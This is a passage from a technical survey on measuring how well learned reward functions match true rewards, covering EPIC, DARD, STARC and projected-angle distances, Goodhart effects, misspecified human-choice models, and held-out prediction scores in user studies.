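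EPIC places the glitch reward farther from the true reward than the corridor reward is. DARD puts the two in the right order, but the glitch reward's distance is still not zero, because the last term of DARD's formula can pair states that no move connects. For example, for the step from shelf to corridor, S′ can be the shelf and S″ the table.

Wulfe and colleagues learned a reward for a simulated task in which an agent has to cross a scene of bouncing balls, and it trained agents as well as the shaped true reward did. Measured on random moves, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.69, about the same as an unrelated reward's would be, while its DARD distance was 0.03. On a robot-arm task, EPIC placed a reward learned from preferences slightly closer to the true reward (0.165) than one learned from labels (0.182), but policies trained on the preference-based reward earned 33 and those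 trained on the label-based reward earned 82. DARD placed the label-based reward closer (0.050 versus 0.064), although that gap is narrow for such a large difference in performance.

DARD assumes that the environment will stay roughly as modelled. Wulfe and colleagues also report that it works badly when all the moves available from a state have nearly the same reward, as can happen when time steps are short and the reward changes smoothly with distance. The comparison then mostly measures noise in the learned reward. They had this problem in the maze that Gleave and colleagues used.

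### Sound and complete distances

Skalse and colleagues argue that neither EPIC nor DARD measures exactly what matters, and they give two conditions for a distance that does. Both conditions concern pairs of policies where the second reward function rates policy B at least as high as policy A.

- A distance is *sound* if switching from A to B can never lose more true reward than a constant times the distance times the range of the true reward, from the worst policy's total to the best one's.
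- It is *complete* if for any two rewards there is some such pair whose loss is at least another constant times the distance times that range.

Soundness means that a small distance rules out a large loss. Completeness means that a large distance always reflects a possible loss, so harmless differences cannot make the distance large.

EPIC fails both conditions. Its limit on regret grows with the size of the reward function, not with the range of total rewards that policies can achieve, and the size can be enormous even when the range is tiny. The geometric limit |w*|·D·sin θ has the same weakness. Skalse and colleagues also prove that some rewards have a positive EPIC distance even though they rank policies the same way in every environment. For DARD, they give a counterexample with three states in a fixed cycle, where actions have no effect and the two rewards differ only on impossible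 moves. All policies are equally good under both rewards, but their DARD distance is above zero.

Their own family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), first removes both shaping and S′-redistribution, then divides each reward by its size, and only then measures how far apart the results are. One way to do the first step uses the value V(s) of a state, the total reward an agent can expect from there under some fixed policy, such as moving at random:

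C(s, a) = average over next states of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)

This formula uses only moves that can happen, so the glitch reward has a STARC distance of exactly 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete, and that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors. In this sense, no better distance exists, although Skalse adds that this holds for one informative way of defining similarity.

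STARC's measured advantage is more modest than the theorems suggest. On 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments with 32 states, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance above. The correlation also depended on the formula for the size of a reward. With a different formula, STARC reached 0.873, while a variant of EPIC fell to 0.052.

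In a continuous robot-arm environment, Skalse and colleagues could only estimate the distance from samples. On a scale from 0 to 2, they estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the real distance is 0. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with a second, lesser target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated true reward. This order is right, so the estimate can rank candidates, but a value of 0.90 does not by itself show that two rewards disagree.

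### The projected angle and falling true reward

The projected angle of Karwowski and colleagues belongs to the STARC family and is the closest to cosine similarity. It starts from the lists of rewards and of action frequencies described earlier.

No policy can choose these frequencies freely, because a robot can only leave the corridor as often as it has arrived or started there. In the example, each of the three states puts one such constraint on the seven move frequencies, so policies can differ in only four independent directions. Projecting the two reward lists onto those directions removes everything that no policy could affect. After projection, the angle to the original reward is zero for the shaped and glitch rewards, which order all policies as the original does, and 57 degrees for the corridor reward.

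Karwowski and colleagues used the angle to study Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. They generated grids, grids with cliffs, random environments and branching trees. In each, they blended a random true reward with a second random reward to get ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy increasingly hard and tracked the true reward.

Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose at first and ended below its peak in 19.3 percent of the experiments. This rate comes from random rewards in small environments, so it doesn't measure how often a reward learned from a person's choices would fail this way. It also excludes cases where optimizing the proxy steadily raises the true reward but leaves it far below the maximum.

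The true reward drops because the achievable frequencies form a solid with flat faces. While training moves through the interior, it goes straight in the direction of the projected proxy, and the true reward rises as long as the angle is below 90 degrees. When training reaches a face, it has to slide along it. The part of the proxy's direction that lies in the face may point away from the true reward, and if so, every further gain in the proxy lowers the true reward. Training turns again at each new face, and the same thing can happen there. A smaller angle reduces the risk at every turn.

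The stopping rule mentioned earlier is based on this picture. It halts training as soon as any reward within the assumed angle could start to fall, even though most of the others would still be rising, which is why it lost so much reward on average. The losses were smaller when the angle was small. But if the assumed limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the true reward may fall as far as it would have without the rule. An ordinary cosine can't be used to set the limit, because a tiny angle between weight vectors can correspond to a large projected angle.

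### Rewards known for only a few moves

All these distances work best when the experimenter can look up the reward for any move, but a dataset of recorded behaviour may contain rewards only for the moves that occurred. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that a ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 pairs of a state and a next state, but an agent that moves one square at a time makes fewer than 400 different moves.

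When moves are missing from the data, EPIC's averages are inaccurate and don't remove all of the shaping. Nyanhongo and colleagues showed this by applying 1,000 random shapings to a constant reward over eight states. The canonical reward for a given move should be the same under every shaping, and with complete data it was. Its standard deviation was 2.84 with a third of the moves missing and 7.36 with 77 percent missing.

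The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) takes its averages over states that follow one another in the data, and adds four more averages whose potentials cancel the leftover shaping. The proven upper bound on SRRD's relative error from leftover shaping is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. But this relative error is divided by the number of terms in the formula. SRRD has eight terms and DARD has four, which alone accounts for the factor of two between them.

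The experiments are better evidence. In two simulated domains, Nyanhongo and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped copy of itself, sampling moves separately for each. The correct distance was therefore 0, and SRRD approached it with less data than DARD or EPIC. When agents could move only to neighbouring squares, coverage stayed below 10 percent, and EPIC did barely better than a plain correlation that ignores shaping.

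Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to recognise agents by their rewards. A classifier compared a new reward with labelled ones and chose the agent most common among the nearest. They tested 28 combinations of domain and reward type, with domains that included a combat game, robot manipulation and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 combinations and than DARD in 24. The gain was largest for hand-specified rewards, some of which had added shaping. In StarCraft II, for instance, SRRD reached 76.5 percent accuracy and EPIC 67.4 percent with the game's own score as the reward, but 74.8 and 74.1 percent with rewards inferred by one standard method. Recognising an agent is a different task from predicting how well a robot will behave with a learned reward, and they did not measure regret.

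Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of the comparison because of how much compute it needs. Its value functions require repeated computation over the whole environment, which can take as much compute as the policy training these distances are supposed to avoid.

### Tests on newer learned rewards

Recent results with EPIC are less encouraging than those from the maze. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies methods that improve a reward over several rounds, and uses EPIC to compare the best reward from each round with the benchmark's reward. The trained policies improved, but the rewards did not get closer to the benchmark's. The rank correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark score was −0.08 across a set of robot manipulation tasks and +0.08 across a set of tasks with simulated moving bodies, though it reached ±0.4 on individual tasks.

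This result does not cleanly refute EPIC, because two features of the experiment could have weakened the correlation. The coverage distribution came from a competent policy, so it was the same narrow kind that gave Mirage a distance of zero. Keeping only each round's best reward also narrows the range of scores, which tends to weaken a correlation. The result is consistent with the theory too, since EPIC distance gives only an upper bound on regret, and a reward far from the true one can still train a good policy. But it does mean that a large EPIC distance is weak evidence against a learned reward.

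*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses EPIC to score predicted rewards for tasks described in words. Its rewards depend only on the state, so the canonical form subtracts a constant, as it did for the original and corridor rewards, and the distance reduces to a correlation. The paper computes the distance for each trajectory and averages the results, so the score doesn't measure whether rewards are comparable between trajectories. If one trajectory completes a task and another barely starts it, a predictor whose rewards rise from 0 to 1 on both can have a distance of 0 on each and still fail to tell which went better.

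### Who supplies the true reward

Like the cosine, these distances require the true reward, which nobody has for a real person. Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways around this. First, a benchmark's builders could learn a stand-in reward from a very large set of human data and compare other rewards with it. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, another reward's distance from the true reward is at most 0.05 more than its distance from the stand-in. But nobody can check whether the stand-in is that close without the true reward. Second, they could compare many learned rewards with one another and trust the largest cluster because several methods arrived at it, although methods that share a mistaken choice model would also agree with one another.

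The distances also don't test the assumed model of the user. Gleave and colleagues generated their training data from the true reward, and Wulfe and colleagues generated their preference labels from true returns. A distance of 0.07 for a reward learned from such preferences shows how well the method works on a simulated user who judges by exactly the true reward and answers as programmed.

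## Experiments and theorems on users who do not fit the learner's assumptions

Every score discussed so far, from the cosine to STARC, compares a learned reward with one that the experimenter specified. In most of these tests, the experimenter also simulated the user, with a program that weighs the same features as the learner and answers by the formula the learner assumes. A cosine near 1 then shows that the learner can recover the program's weights from its answers, but not whether people have such weights, because the program's answers don't depend on what people are like.

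Some researchers have therefore deliberately broken the learner's assumptions by hiding features from it, changing how the user judges, and flipping some of the answers.

### Features the learner does not have

Suppose a user has five equal weights and the learner has only four of the five features. If the learner recovers those four weights exactly, the cosine over the shared features is 1. Over all five features, it is 0.89, the same as if the learner had given zero weight to a feature it knew about. Researchers can compute both numbers in a simulation, but they can't compute the second for a real user because it requires the weight on a feature that nobody listed.

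This example is mild because it assumes the missing feature is unrelated to the others. Suppose instead that a user likes speed (weight 1) and distance from other cars (1) but dislikes cabin noise (−1), and that the learner has no noise feature. All three features are standardised and normally distributed, and noise has a correlation of 0.8 with speed. An extra unit of speed then adds 1 unit of reward and, on average, subtracts 0.8 through noise. After many random questions, the learner's weights for speed and distance approach a ratio of 0.2 to 1.

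| Weights on speed and distance | Cosine on the shared features | Wrong predictions, fast cars are noisy | Wrong predictions, noise unrelated to speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 1), what the learner finds | 0.83 | 17% | 26% |
| (1, 1), the user's own | 1 | 25% | 20% |

As long as fast cars are noisy, the learner's weights predict choices better than the user's own weights on the two features do. With quiet electric cars, the user's own weights predict better.

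Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how hidden features affect reward learning, using a simulated robot that feeds a patient. A policy trained on the learned reward succeeded in 97.3 percent of attempts when the learner could observe everything the true reward depends on, but in only 4.0 percent when it could not observe the food. The robot still brought the spoon to the patient's mouth, but it spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0 percent of attempts with the same restricted view, so the robot did not need to see the food to do the task. It failed because the learned reward put too much weight on the remaining features, including joint angles that are irrelevant to the task.

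### Accurate predictions from the wrong features

Adding every relevant feature doesn't solve the problem. For each of three simulated tasks, Tien and colleagues generated 52,326 comparisons and trained a neural network reward on them. They then trained one policy on that reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Held-out choices predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
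|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The figure is 60.3 percent for feeding and 97.3 percent in the hidden-food experiment, so the result varies considerably between set-ups. Weak policy training can't explain the failures, because the failing policies score higher than the successful ones under the learned rewards. In the feeding task, the failing policy scores 277 and the successful one 124.

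The feeding robot had learned from trajectories that nearly all approached the mouth from the front. On these trajectories, the signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth works as well as the distance between them. The learned reward relied on the signed difference, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and towards the back of the head. In the reaching task, joint speed was slightly correlated with the true reward and received a small positive weight, so the robot folded its arm and spun at speeds far outside the training data. In a linear reward, a small spurious weight like this barely lowers the cosine, which is still 0.995 when the spurious weight is one tenth as long as the true weight vector.

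In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built a spurious correlation into the training data. In their simulated tasks, a robot arm has to handle the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training, and they then swapped the colours. To address the confusion, they collect a reason with each choice, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space that represents trajectories. Training makes the part of each trajectory's representation along that direction explain the choice, and pushes the rest to contribute equally to both trajectories' rewards.

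| Share of picking choices predicted correctly | Object data, training colours | Object data, swapped | Images, training colours | Images, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons, one task | 0.980 | 0.540 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| No reasons, two tasks | 0.953 | 0.600 | 0.870 | 0.167 |
| Reasons, two tasks | 0.993 | 0.820 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

A learner with two features, size and redness, shows how this can happen. If the larger cube is always the red one, no comparison can separate a preference for size from a preference for red, and a Bayesian learner with no initial bias gives them equal weight. It gets every training comparison right, but every colour-swapped pair is a tie, which would give an accuracy of about 0.5, close to the 0.540 in the table. An accuracy of 0.167 means that the reward mostly followed colour. In the two-feature case, the cosine would be 0.71 and would reveal the confusion,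 which accuracy on held-out training pairs would not, provided the experimenter had listed colour as a feature.

Reasons helped less consistently when training covered more tasks. When Hwang and colleagues trained on four tasks with object data, the method with reasons scored higher than the method without them on swapped picking (0.773 to 0.707) but lower on pulling (0.860 to 0.907). With images, reasons helped on all four tasks. The simulated user always gave the true reason, so these experiments have the same circularity as the cosine tests. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be noisy or costly to collect. Cost may be the smaller problem, since accuracy on swapped picking was still 0.783 when only a quarter of the choices came with a reason.

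### Judging by summed reward or by the quality of decisions

Even with the right features, the learner can be wrong about how people turn a reward into a choice. Many studies show people short clips, called segments, instead of complete trajectories, and assume that people prefer the clip with the higher summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far each clip departs from the best possible decisions. They call this quantity regret, but it belongs to a clip and not to a learned reward, so "segment regret" is a clearer name here. When actions have certain outcomes, it is

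segment regret = V*(start) − [summed reward + V*(end)]

where V* is the total reward that the best policy would collect from a state onwards. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall but the clip ends before the crash. In another clip, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward and the second has the lower segment regret.

The following example shows how the mismatch affects the cosine. A robot loses 1 unit of reward per step until it reaches a goal. The reward features are steps taken (true weight −1) and progress towards the goal in squares (true weight 0). Clip A shows the robot taking two steps towards the goal, and clip B shows it taking two steps away.

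| | Clip A | Clip B | Probability that the user picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | −2 | −2 | 0.50 |
| Segment regret | 0 | 4 | 0.98 |

If the simulated user answers by segment regret while the learner assumes summed reward, the learner can explain the 98 percent only by giving progress a weight of 1. The clips give it no information about the weight on steps, because both have two steps. If it leaves that weight at 0, its estimate is (0, 1) and the cosine is 0. This estimate rewards the robot for reaching the goal but not for getting there quickly, because every route to the goal makes the same total progress.

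With clips of different lengths, the learner would also recover the weight of −1 on steps. Its estimate would then be (−1, 1), which is the true reward plus potential shaping, with V* as the potential. The cosine is only 0.71, as with the shaped weights in the previous section, but the robot still takes the shortest route. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake more generally. The low cosine is a fair warning in the first case but overstates the harm in the second.

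Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on segment regret identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Answers based on summed reward don't guarantee this if they contain no noise, if trajectories from the same state can differ in length, or if clips are a single step long. Knox and colleagues also collected people's preferences in a grid world, where segment regret predicted choices better than summed reward did and led to better policies. The evidence comes from a single task with deterministic outcomes, and the regret model relies on people being able to recognise good decisions.

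If outcomes are certain, the mismatch disappears for two complete trajectories that start in the same state and end the task, because the two models give identical probabilities. It matters more for a few seconds of driving that end with the car still on the road. Knox and colleagues suspect that training or interface design can lead people to judge according to either model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores that possibility and notes that summed reward remains attractive because it is simpler to learn with.

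### Options the person never considered

A learner knows what the options were when a person compares two trajectories, but when it learns from a demonstration, it has to assume which other trajectories the person could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman et al., 2021) studies what happens when that assumption is wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites it for the finding that the consequences are catastrophic in some cases.

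A small example shows how the error builds up. A driver who cares only about speed takes the main road (speed 2, scenery 1) instead of a back street (speed 1, scenery 0). The driver doesn't know about a new bypass (speed 4, scenery 0), but the learner assumes they do. The learner considers two possibilities, that the driver cares only about speed or only about scenery, and β is 1.

| Candidate | Probability of the main road, two known routes | Probability of the main road, bypass included |
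|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Scenery only | 0.73 | 0.58 |

With the correct set of routes, the trip gives no evidence about which candidate is right. But if the learner wrongly includes the bypass, its belief in the scenery-lover, the wrong candidate, rises from 50 to 83 percent after one trip and to 99 percent after three.

### False answers

The Bradley-Terry model allows for mistakes, but mainly between options that are nearly equal. People can also choose a much worse option because they misread a question or press the wrong button. In the driving example from the first section, suppose the user, who cares only about distance, picks the wrong trajectory by accident. The mistake makes the true weights less probable relative to caring only about speed, by a factor of 6 with β at 1 and about 22,000 with β at 5. In both cases, two correct answers to the same question are enough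 to offset the mistake.

A method that deletes every reward function that contradicts an answer can't recover in this way. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, prove that a single false answer permanently removes the true reward from such a method's candidates. They instead collect answers in batches, usually of ten, and count how many each candidate agrees with. If the experimenter allows for 20 percent false answers, a candidate survives if it agrees with at least eight of the ten. The true reward survives as long as no batch contains more false answers than the experimenter allowed for.

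The experiments test the method on simulated users whose answers are flipped at random. The score is the true reward of the resulting behaviour, and the baseline is a standard method that fits a Bradley-Terry model.

| Task | Method | No false answers | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | Baseline | 143.3 | 101.4 | 52.3 | 42.8 |
| | Batch cutting | 137.8 | 137.0 | 130.7 | 111.3 |
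| Walking | Baseline | 444.4 | 421.2 | 401.8 | 277.0 |
| | Batch cutting | 459.4 | 441.4 | 447.1 | 417.2 |
| Humanoid standing up | Baseline | 107.0 | 85.6 | 84.2 | 69.3 |
| | Batch cutting | 134.7 | 148.0 | 117.9 | 106.5 |

In these runs, Xie and colleagues set the allowance to the actual share of false answers, which nobody would know for a real person. In a separate test on the walking task with 20 percent false answers, an allowance of 30 percent made little difference, while an allowance of 0 hurt performance badly. Overestimating therefore seems safer, although it probably requires more questions. Random flips are easier to outvote than a person's consistent misunderstanding, which would bias every batch in the same direction.

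Tien and colleagues tested four kinds of imperfect user on their own tasks. One answered with Bradley-Terry noise, one gave slightly less weight to the earlier parts of a trajectory, one skipped pairs in which both trajectories were bad, and one gave the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. Accuracy on held-out choices stayed high while the policies became much worse. Some rewards with 99.5 percent validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than rewards that were trained on less data and had 98.5 percent accuracy.

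EPIC was no better as a warning when Tien and colleagues measured it on the training data. The rewards learned from imperfect users were closer to the true reward on that data than those learned from a perfect user, but farther from it on the states the trained policies visited. An experimenter can only make the second measurement after training the policy.

### How much damage a small mismatch does

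*Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, simulates people with various biases and finds that some biases help a learner that knows about them. The learner does much worse when it always assumes Boltzmann choices, and the loss from this wrong assumption is much larger than the differences between biases. In one of the paper's grid worlds, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see the better one farther away. The learner concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

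No model of people is perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one theorem against this claim and one in favour, both for demonstrations rather than choices. The error in the reward is the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. The mismatch between the assumed model and people's actual behaviour is measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities each gives to every action.

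The negative theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a wheel. For any dataset and any assumed model, a person could differ arbitrarily little from the model in every state and still have an inferred reward whose squared error exceeds half the largest possible value. To construct this person, Hong and colleagues start from the assumed model and raise the probability of actions in tiny intervals around those in the dataset, but only for one particular true reward. This barely changes the person's overall behaviour, but the learner's data contain only actions from those intervals, so the evidence changes completely. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

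The positive theorem rules these spikes out. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards, by at least a constant c, as the reward parameters change. Then

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

so improving the model of the person tightens the limit on the error. Roughly, the condition means that raising the reward of chocolate can't push someone who already prefers chocolate back to vanilla. It can fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid where going up is the best move when a reward parameter is low or high, but not in between.

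For Bradley-Terry choices with linear rewards, the curvature depends on the questions. If no question varies a feature, the likelihood is flat in the direction of that feature's weight, so c is 0 and the theorem gives no limit. The limit can also be very loose. Hong and colleagues derive a version for people who misjudge how often their actions go wrong. With the five actions, maximum reward of 3 and discount factor of 0.98 from their grid experiment, it allows a KL divergence of up to 75,000 times the misjudgement, although the squared error in that experiment can't exceed 4.

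Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove this kind of error. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that can't observe the true state and has to infer it with an imperfect model. The paper's upper bound on the reward error has separate terms for the number of comparisons, the mismatch between model and world, and a correction that keeps the calculation stable. Only the first term is certain to vanish as the number of comparisons grows. If cosine similarity levels off below 1, it may therefore be limited by the mismatch.

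Skalse and Abate study which mismatches a learner can tolerate. They consider three standard assumptions about a demonstrator: that the person acts optimally, that their choices are Boltzmann-rational, and that they maximise reward while keeping their actions as random as possible. For each assumption, they give necessary and sufficient conditions on how far the person may depart from it before the learner draws a faulty conclusion. They do this for a strict standard, which requires the inferred reward to be equivalent to the true one, and for a looser standard that uses STARC distances. The looser standard avoids a weakness in the theorems of Hong and colleagues, which use a squared distance between parameters that depends on units and scale.

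A wrong β is harmless for ranking trajectories, because the learner can compensate by changing the length of the weights, but a wrong discount factor is more serious. Suppose a user with a discount factor of 0.5 values an immediate prize at 1 and a prize two steps away at 3. The later prize is worth only 0.75 now, so the user takes the immediate one. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that the user values the later prize at less than about 1.23, and repeated choices of the same kind strengthen that conclusion.

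### Values and irrationality in the same answers

Learning a person's biases along with their reward does not reliably avoid these problems, because different combinations of the two can predict the same choices. In the choice model, reversing the signs of both β and the weights leaves β w·ψ unchanged. A user with weights w and a β of 1, who usually picks what they like, therefore gives every answer with the same probability as a user with weights −w and a β of −1, who usually picks what they dislike. If the first description is true, a learner that settles on the second predicts every choice equally well but has a cosine of −1. The answers also fit a third description, in which the person has no preferences and answers purely out of habit.

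Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that this problem is general. According to Skalse and Abate, they proved that degenerate solutions always exist when a learner infers the reward and the model of behaviour together from a single stream of data. A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule these out, because a degenerate pair of reward and behaviour model can be as simple as the sensible one. A learner therefore can't use behaviour alone to distinguish what people value from the ways they fail to pursue it.

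Given this result, preference learning is still possible, but the learner needs an assumption about people that doesn't come from their behaviour. "People usually choose what they prefer" is a reasonable one, and fixing β at a positive value builds it in. In a simulation, the experimenter programs the user to satisfy this assumption, so cosine similarity can't test it.

### What a mismatched simulator can test

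Simulated users are still useful because the experimenter can change one thing at a time. A real person may have an unlisted concern, misread a question and judge by an unexpected standard, all in the same session, which makes it hard to tell why a learned reward turned out badly. Simulated users who fit all the learner's assumptions also provide a useful first check, since there is little reason to trust a learner with anyone else if it can't recover their weights.

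Hong and colleagues show how to go further with a simulator and a learner that use different models. One of their runs works like this:

1. Build a grid with a goal worth 3, a nearer stopping point worth 1, and lava. Each move has a 30 percent chance of going in the wrong direction.
2. Simulate a person who thinks that moves go wrong less often than they do, and who therefore heads for the distant goal too readily.
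3. Have the learner infer the value of the goal on the assumption that the person knows the true risk.
4. Record the squared error, then repeat with a more overconfident person.

If the simulated person knows the true risk, this is the usual matched test. The reward, the grid and the learner stay the same, and Hong and colleagues calculated the person's behaviour exactly instead of sampling it, so any added error comes from the overconfidence. Across three grids, the error grew gradually with the mismatch, without the sudden jumps that the negative theorem allows. The error also grew gradually with short-sighted simulated people, and in a lunar landing game with simulated players who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning.

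Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. When the researchers mixed more of this imitated behaviour into the learner's model, the error in the inferred landing site fell. The test uses real human biases, and the true landing site is known because the experimenters chose it. However, the test covers only mistakes in carrying out an assigned task and does not show what the players would have wanted without one.

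A robustness test like this could report the cosine as easily as the squared error, with one curve for the matched user and one for each mismatch. But it can cover only the mismatches the experimenter thinks of. Tien and colleagues, for example, could hide the food from the learner because they already knew the food mattered.

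## Studies with people, where no true weights are known

Cosine similarity and relative reward both require the true weights, which people can't supply. Studies with people therefore compare the learned reward with something they can provide, such as further choices, a rating of the robot's behaviour, a ranking of trajectories, or an opinion on a written summary of their preferences.

### Predicting choices kept out of training

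The usual substitute is to train the learner on some of a person's answers and test it on the rest. Accuracy is the share of these held-out choices in which the person picked the option with the higher estimated reward. Log-likelihood also takes the learner's confidence into account. It adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the learner gave to the person's actual answers:

log-likelihood = ln P(answer 1) + ln P(answer 2) + …

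The best possible score is 0, which a learner gets if it is certain of every answer and always right. The table gives both scores for two learners on five held-out choices. The second learner's weight vector has the same direction as the first's but is ten times as long.

| Estimated reward of A minus B, first learner | Person's choice | Prediction correct? | First learner: probability of that choice | Logarithm | Second learner: probability of that choice | Logarithm |
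|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | yes | 0.881 | −0.13 | 1.000 | 0.00 |
| 1 | A | yes | 0.731 | −0.31 | 1.000 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | B | no | 0.378 | −0.97 | 0.007 | −5.01 |
| −1 | B | yes | 0.731 | −0.31 | 1.000 | 0.00 |
| −2 | B | yes | 0.881 | −0.13 | 1.000 | 0.00 |
| Total | | 4 of 5 | | −1.85 | | −5.01 |

Both learners have an accuracy of 80 percent, and their cosines with any true weights would also be equal. But the second learner's log-likelihood is worse than the −3.47 from guessing by coin toss, because it gave a probability near zero to the one answer it predicted wrongly. Log-likelihood therefore reflects errors in the length of the weights, which don't affect the cosine or accuracy. Its drawback is that one confident mistake can outweigh many good predictions.

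*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* supplemented the cosine with log-likelihood rather than regret in its simulations. Log-likelihood can be computed without a planner, but it can penalise a learner for not knowing things the robot never needs to know. In Wilde and colleagues' simulated driving task with ten features, choosing questions by the maximum-regret rule led to optimal driving but gave worse predictions of held-out answers than random questioning when noise was low. The rule concentrates on trajectories that could be optimal, whereas the held-out questions were random and often compared two mediocre trajectories.

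### Easy questions and inconsistent answers

A held-out score depends on the questions in the test. Suppose a user's weights on speed and distance from other cars are (0.6, 0.8), and the learner believes that only speed matters, with weights (1, 0). The cosine is 0.6. If the user answers without noise and feature differences point in every direction equally often, the accuracy is:

| Held-out pairs | Accuracy |
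|---|---|
| One trajectory is better on both features | 100% |
| All pairs | 70% |
| One trajectory is faster, the other keeps more distance | 41% |

The learner gets a perfect score on the first set because any positive weights would predict the same answers. A set that mostly pairs sensible drives with clumsy ones is therefore a poor test of whether the learner has captured how the user trades speed against distance. On the two-trajectory road from the section on numerical comparisons, this learner would choose the fast drive, which the user likes less.

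Noise in the answers also limits held-out accuracy. If the two options in every held-out pair differ by one unit of true reward and β is 1, the user picks the better option 73 percent of the time, so even the true weights can't predict more answers than that. A learner that ranks one pair in ten wrongly still scores 68.5 percent. With 20 held-out answers from one person, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, far too large to detect the difference.

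Log-likelihood also has a narrow range here, from an average of −0.69 per answer for a coin toss to −0.58 for the true weights. When Wilde and colleagues raised the noise in their driving simulation, the log-likelihoods of their three rules for choosing questions became almost identical.

An experimenter can estimate the limit on accuracy by asking some questions twice. The user in this example would repeat their answer only 61 percent of the time, so the limit would be 73 percent. A person who remembers their first answer will seem more consistent than they are, and the estimated limit will be too high.

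### Two scores for a robot that serves drinks

In 2021, Wilde and colleagues tested slider answers with people as well as in simulation. Participants watched videos of a Fetch robot bringing a customer a drink and taught it which drink to serve and how to move, for instance whether to carry the drink over a pan or behind it. In each condition, they answered ten questions and then rated how well the best trajectory under their learned weights fitted their preferences. In the choice conditions, they could pick either trajectory or answer "About Equal". Participants also answered ten random slider questions, which the researchers held out.

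| Participants | Type of answer and questions | Log-likelihood of held-out answers | Rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Slider, information gain | −29.7 | 4.2 |
| 18 | Slider, random | −36.2 | 3.6 |
| 18 | Choice, random | −51.2 | 3.9 |
| 14 | Slider, information gain | −28.8 | 4.5 |
| 14 | Choice, information gain | −46.0 | 4.2 |

Slider answers led to much better predictions than choices in both studies, but participants' ratings of the learned trajectories did not differ significantly. With random questions, participants rated the trajectory learned from choices slightly higher. Wilde and colleagues suggest that ten answers were enough to find a trajectory people liked among the 120 available, and that the rating does not measure how well the robot can compare the others.

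The held-out questions all used the slider, which might have favoured learners trained on slider answers. Wilde and colleagues checked this in the first study with a smaller test set in which half the questions were choices. The learners trained on slider answers still made significantly better predictions.

The slider had 21 positions, so if the log-likelihoods use natural logarithms, a program that assigned equal probability to every position would score 10 × ln(1/21), or −30.4. The two best conditions barely beat this baseline, and the other three score below it.

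People still liked the trajectories the robot chose, which suggests that it learned something. The model assumes bell-shaped noise, so an answer at the opposite end of the slider from a firm prediction can lower the score by about 18 points, and one or two such answers would account for most of the gap between −51.2 and −29.7. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that their noise model may be inaccurate. So the scores are better evidence of which method predicts best than of how well any of them predicts.

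### Showing people what the model has inferred

A learner can also state its conclusions in words and ask the person whether those conclusions are right. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested this in two preregistered online experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 people and one on films with 449.

The method first prompts a language model for reasons to choose each option in a sample of pairs, then condenses the reasons into ten named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. A text encoder represents every option as a vector of 4,096 numbers, and the method finds a direction in that vector space for each dimension. Participants each made 20 choices. One group only made choices, while the other two also saw three inferences after each choice, such as that they like humour in films. One of these two groups could confirm or delete each inference, and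 the other could change it on a five-level scale. The learner then fitted a Bradley-Terry model with a penalty that pulled the weights towards the edited inferences.

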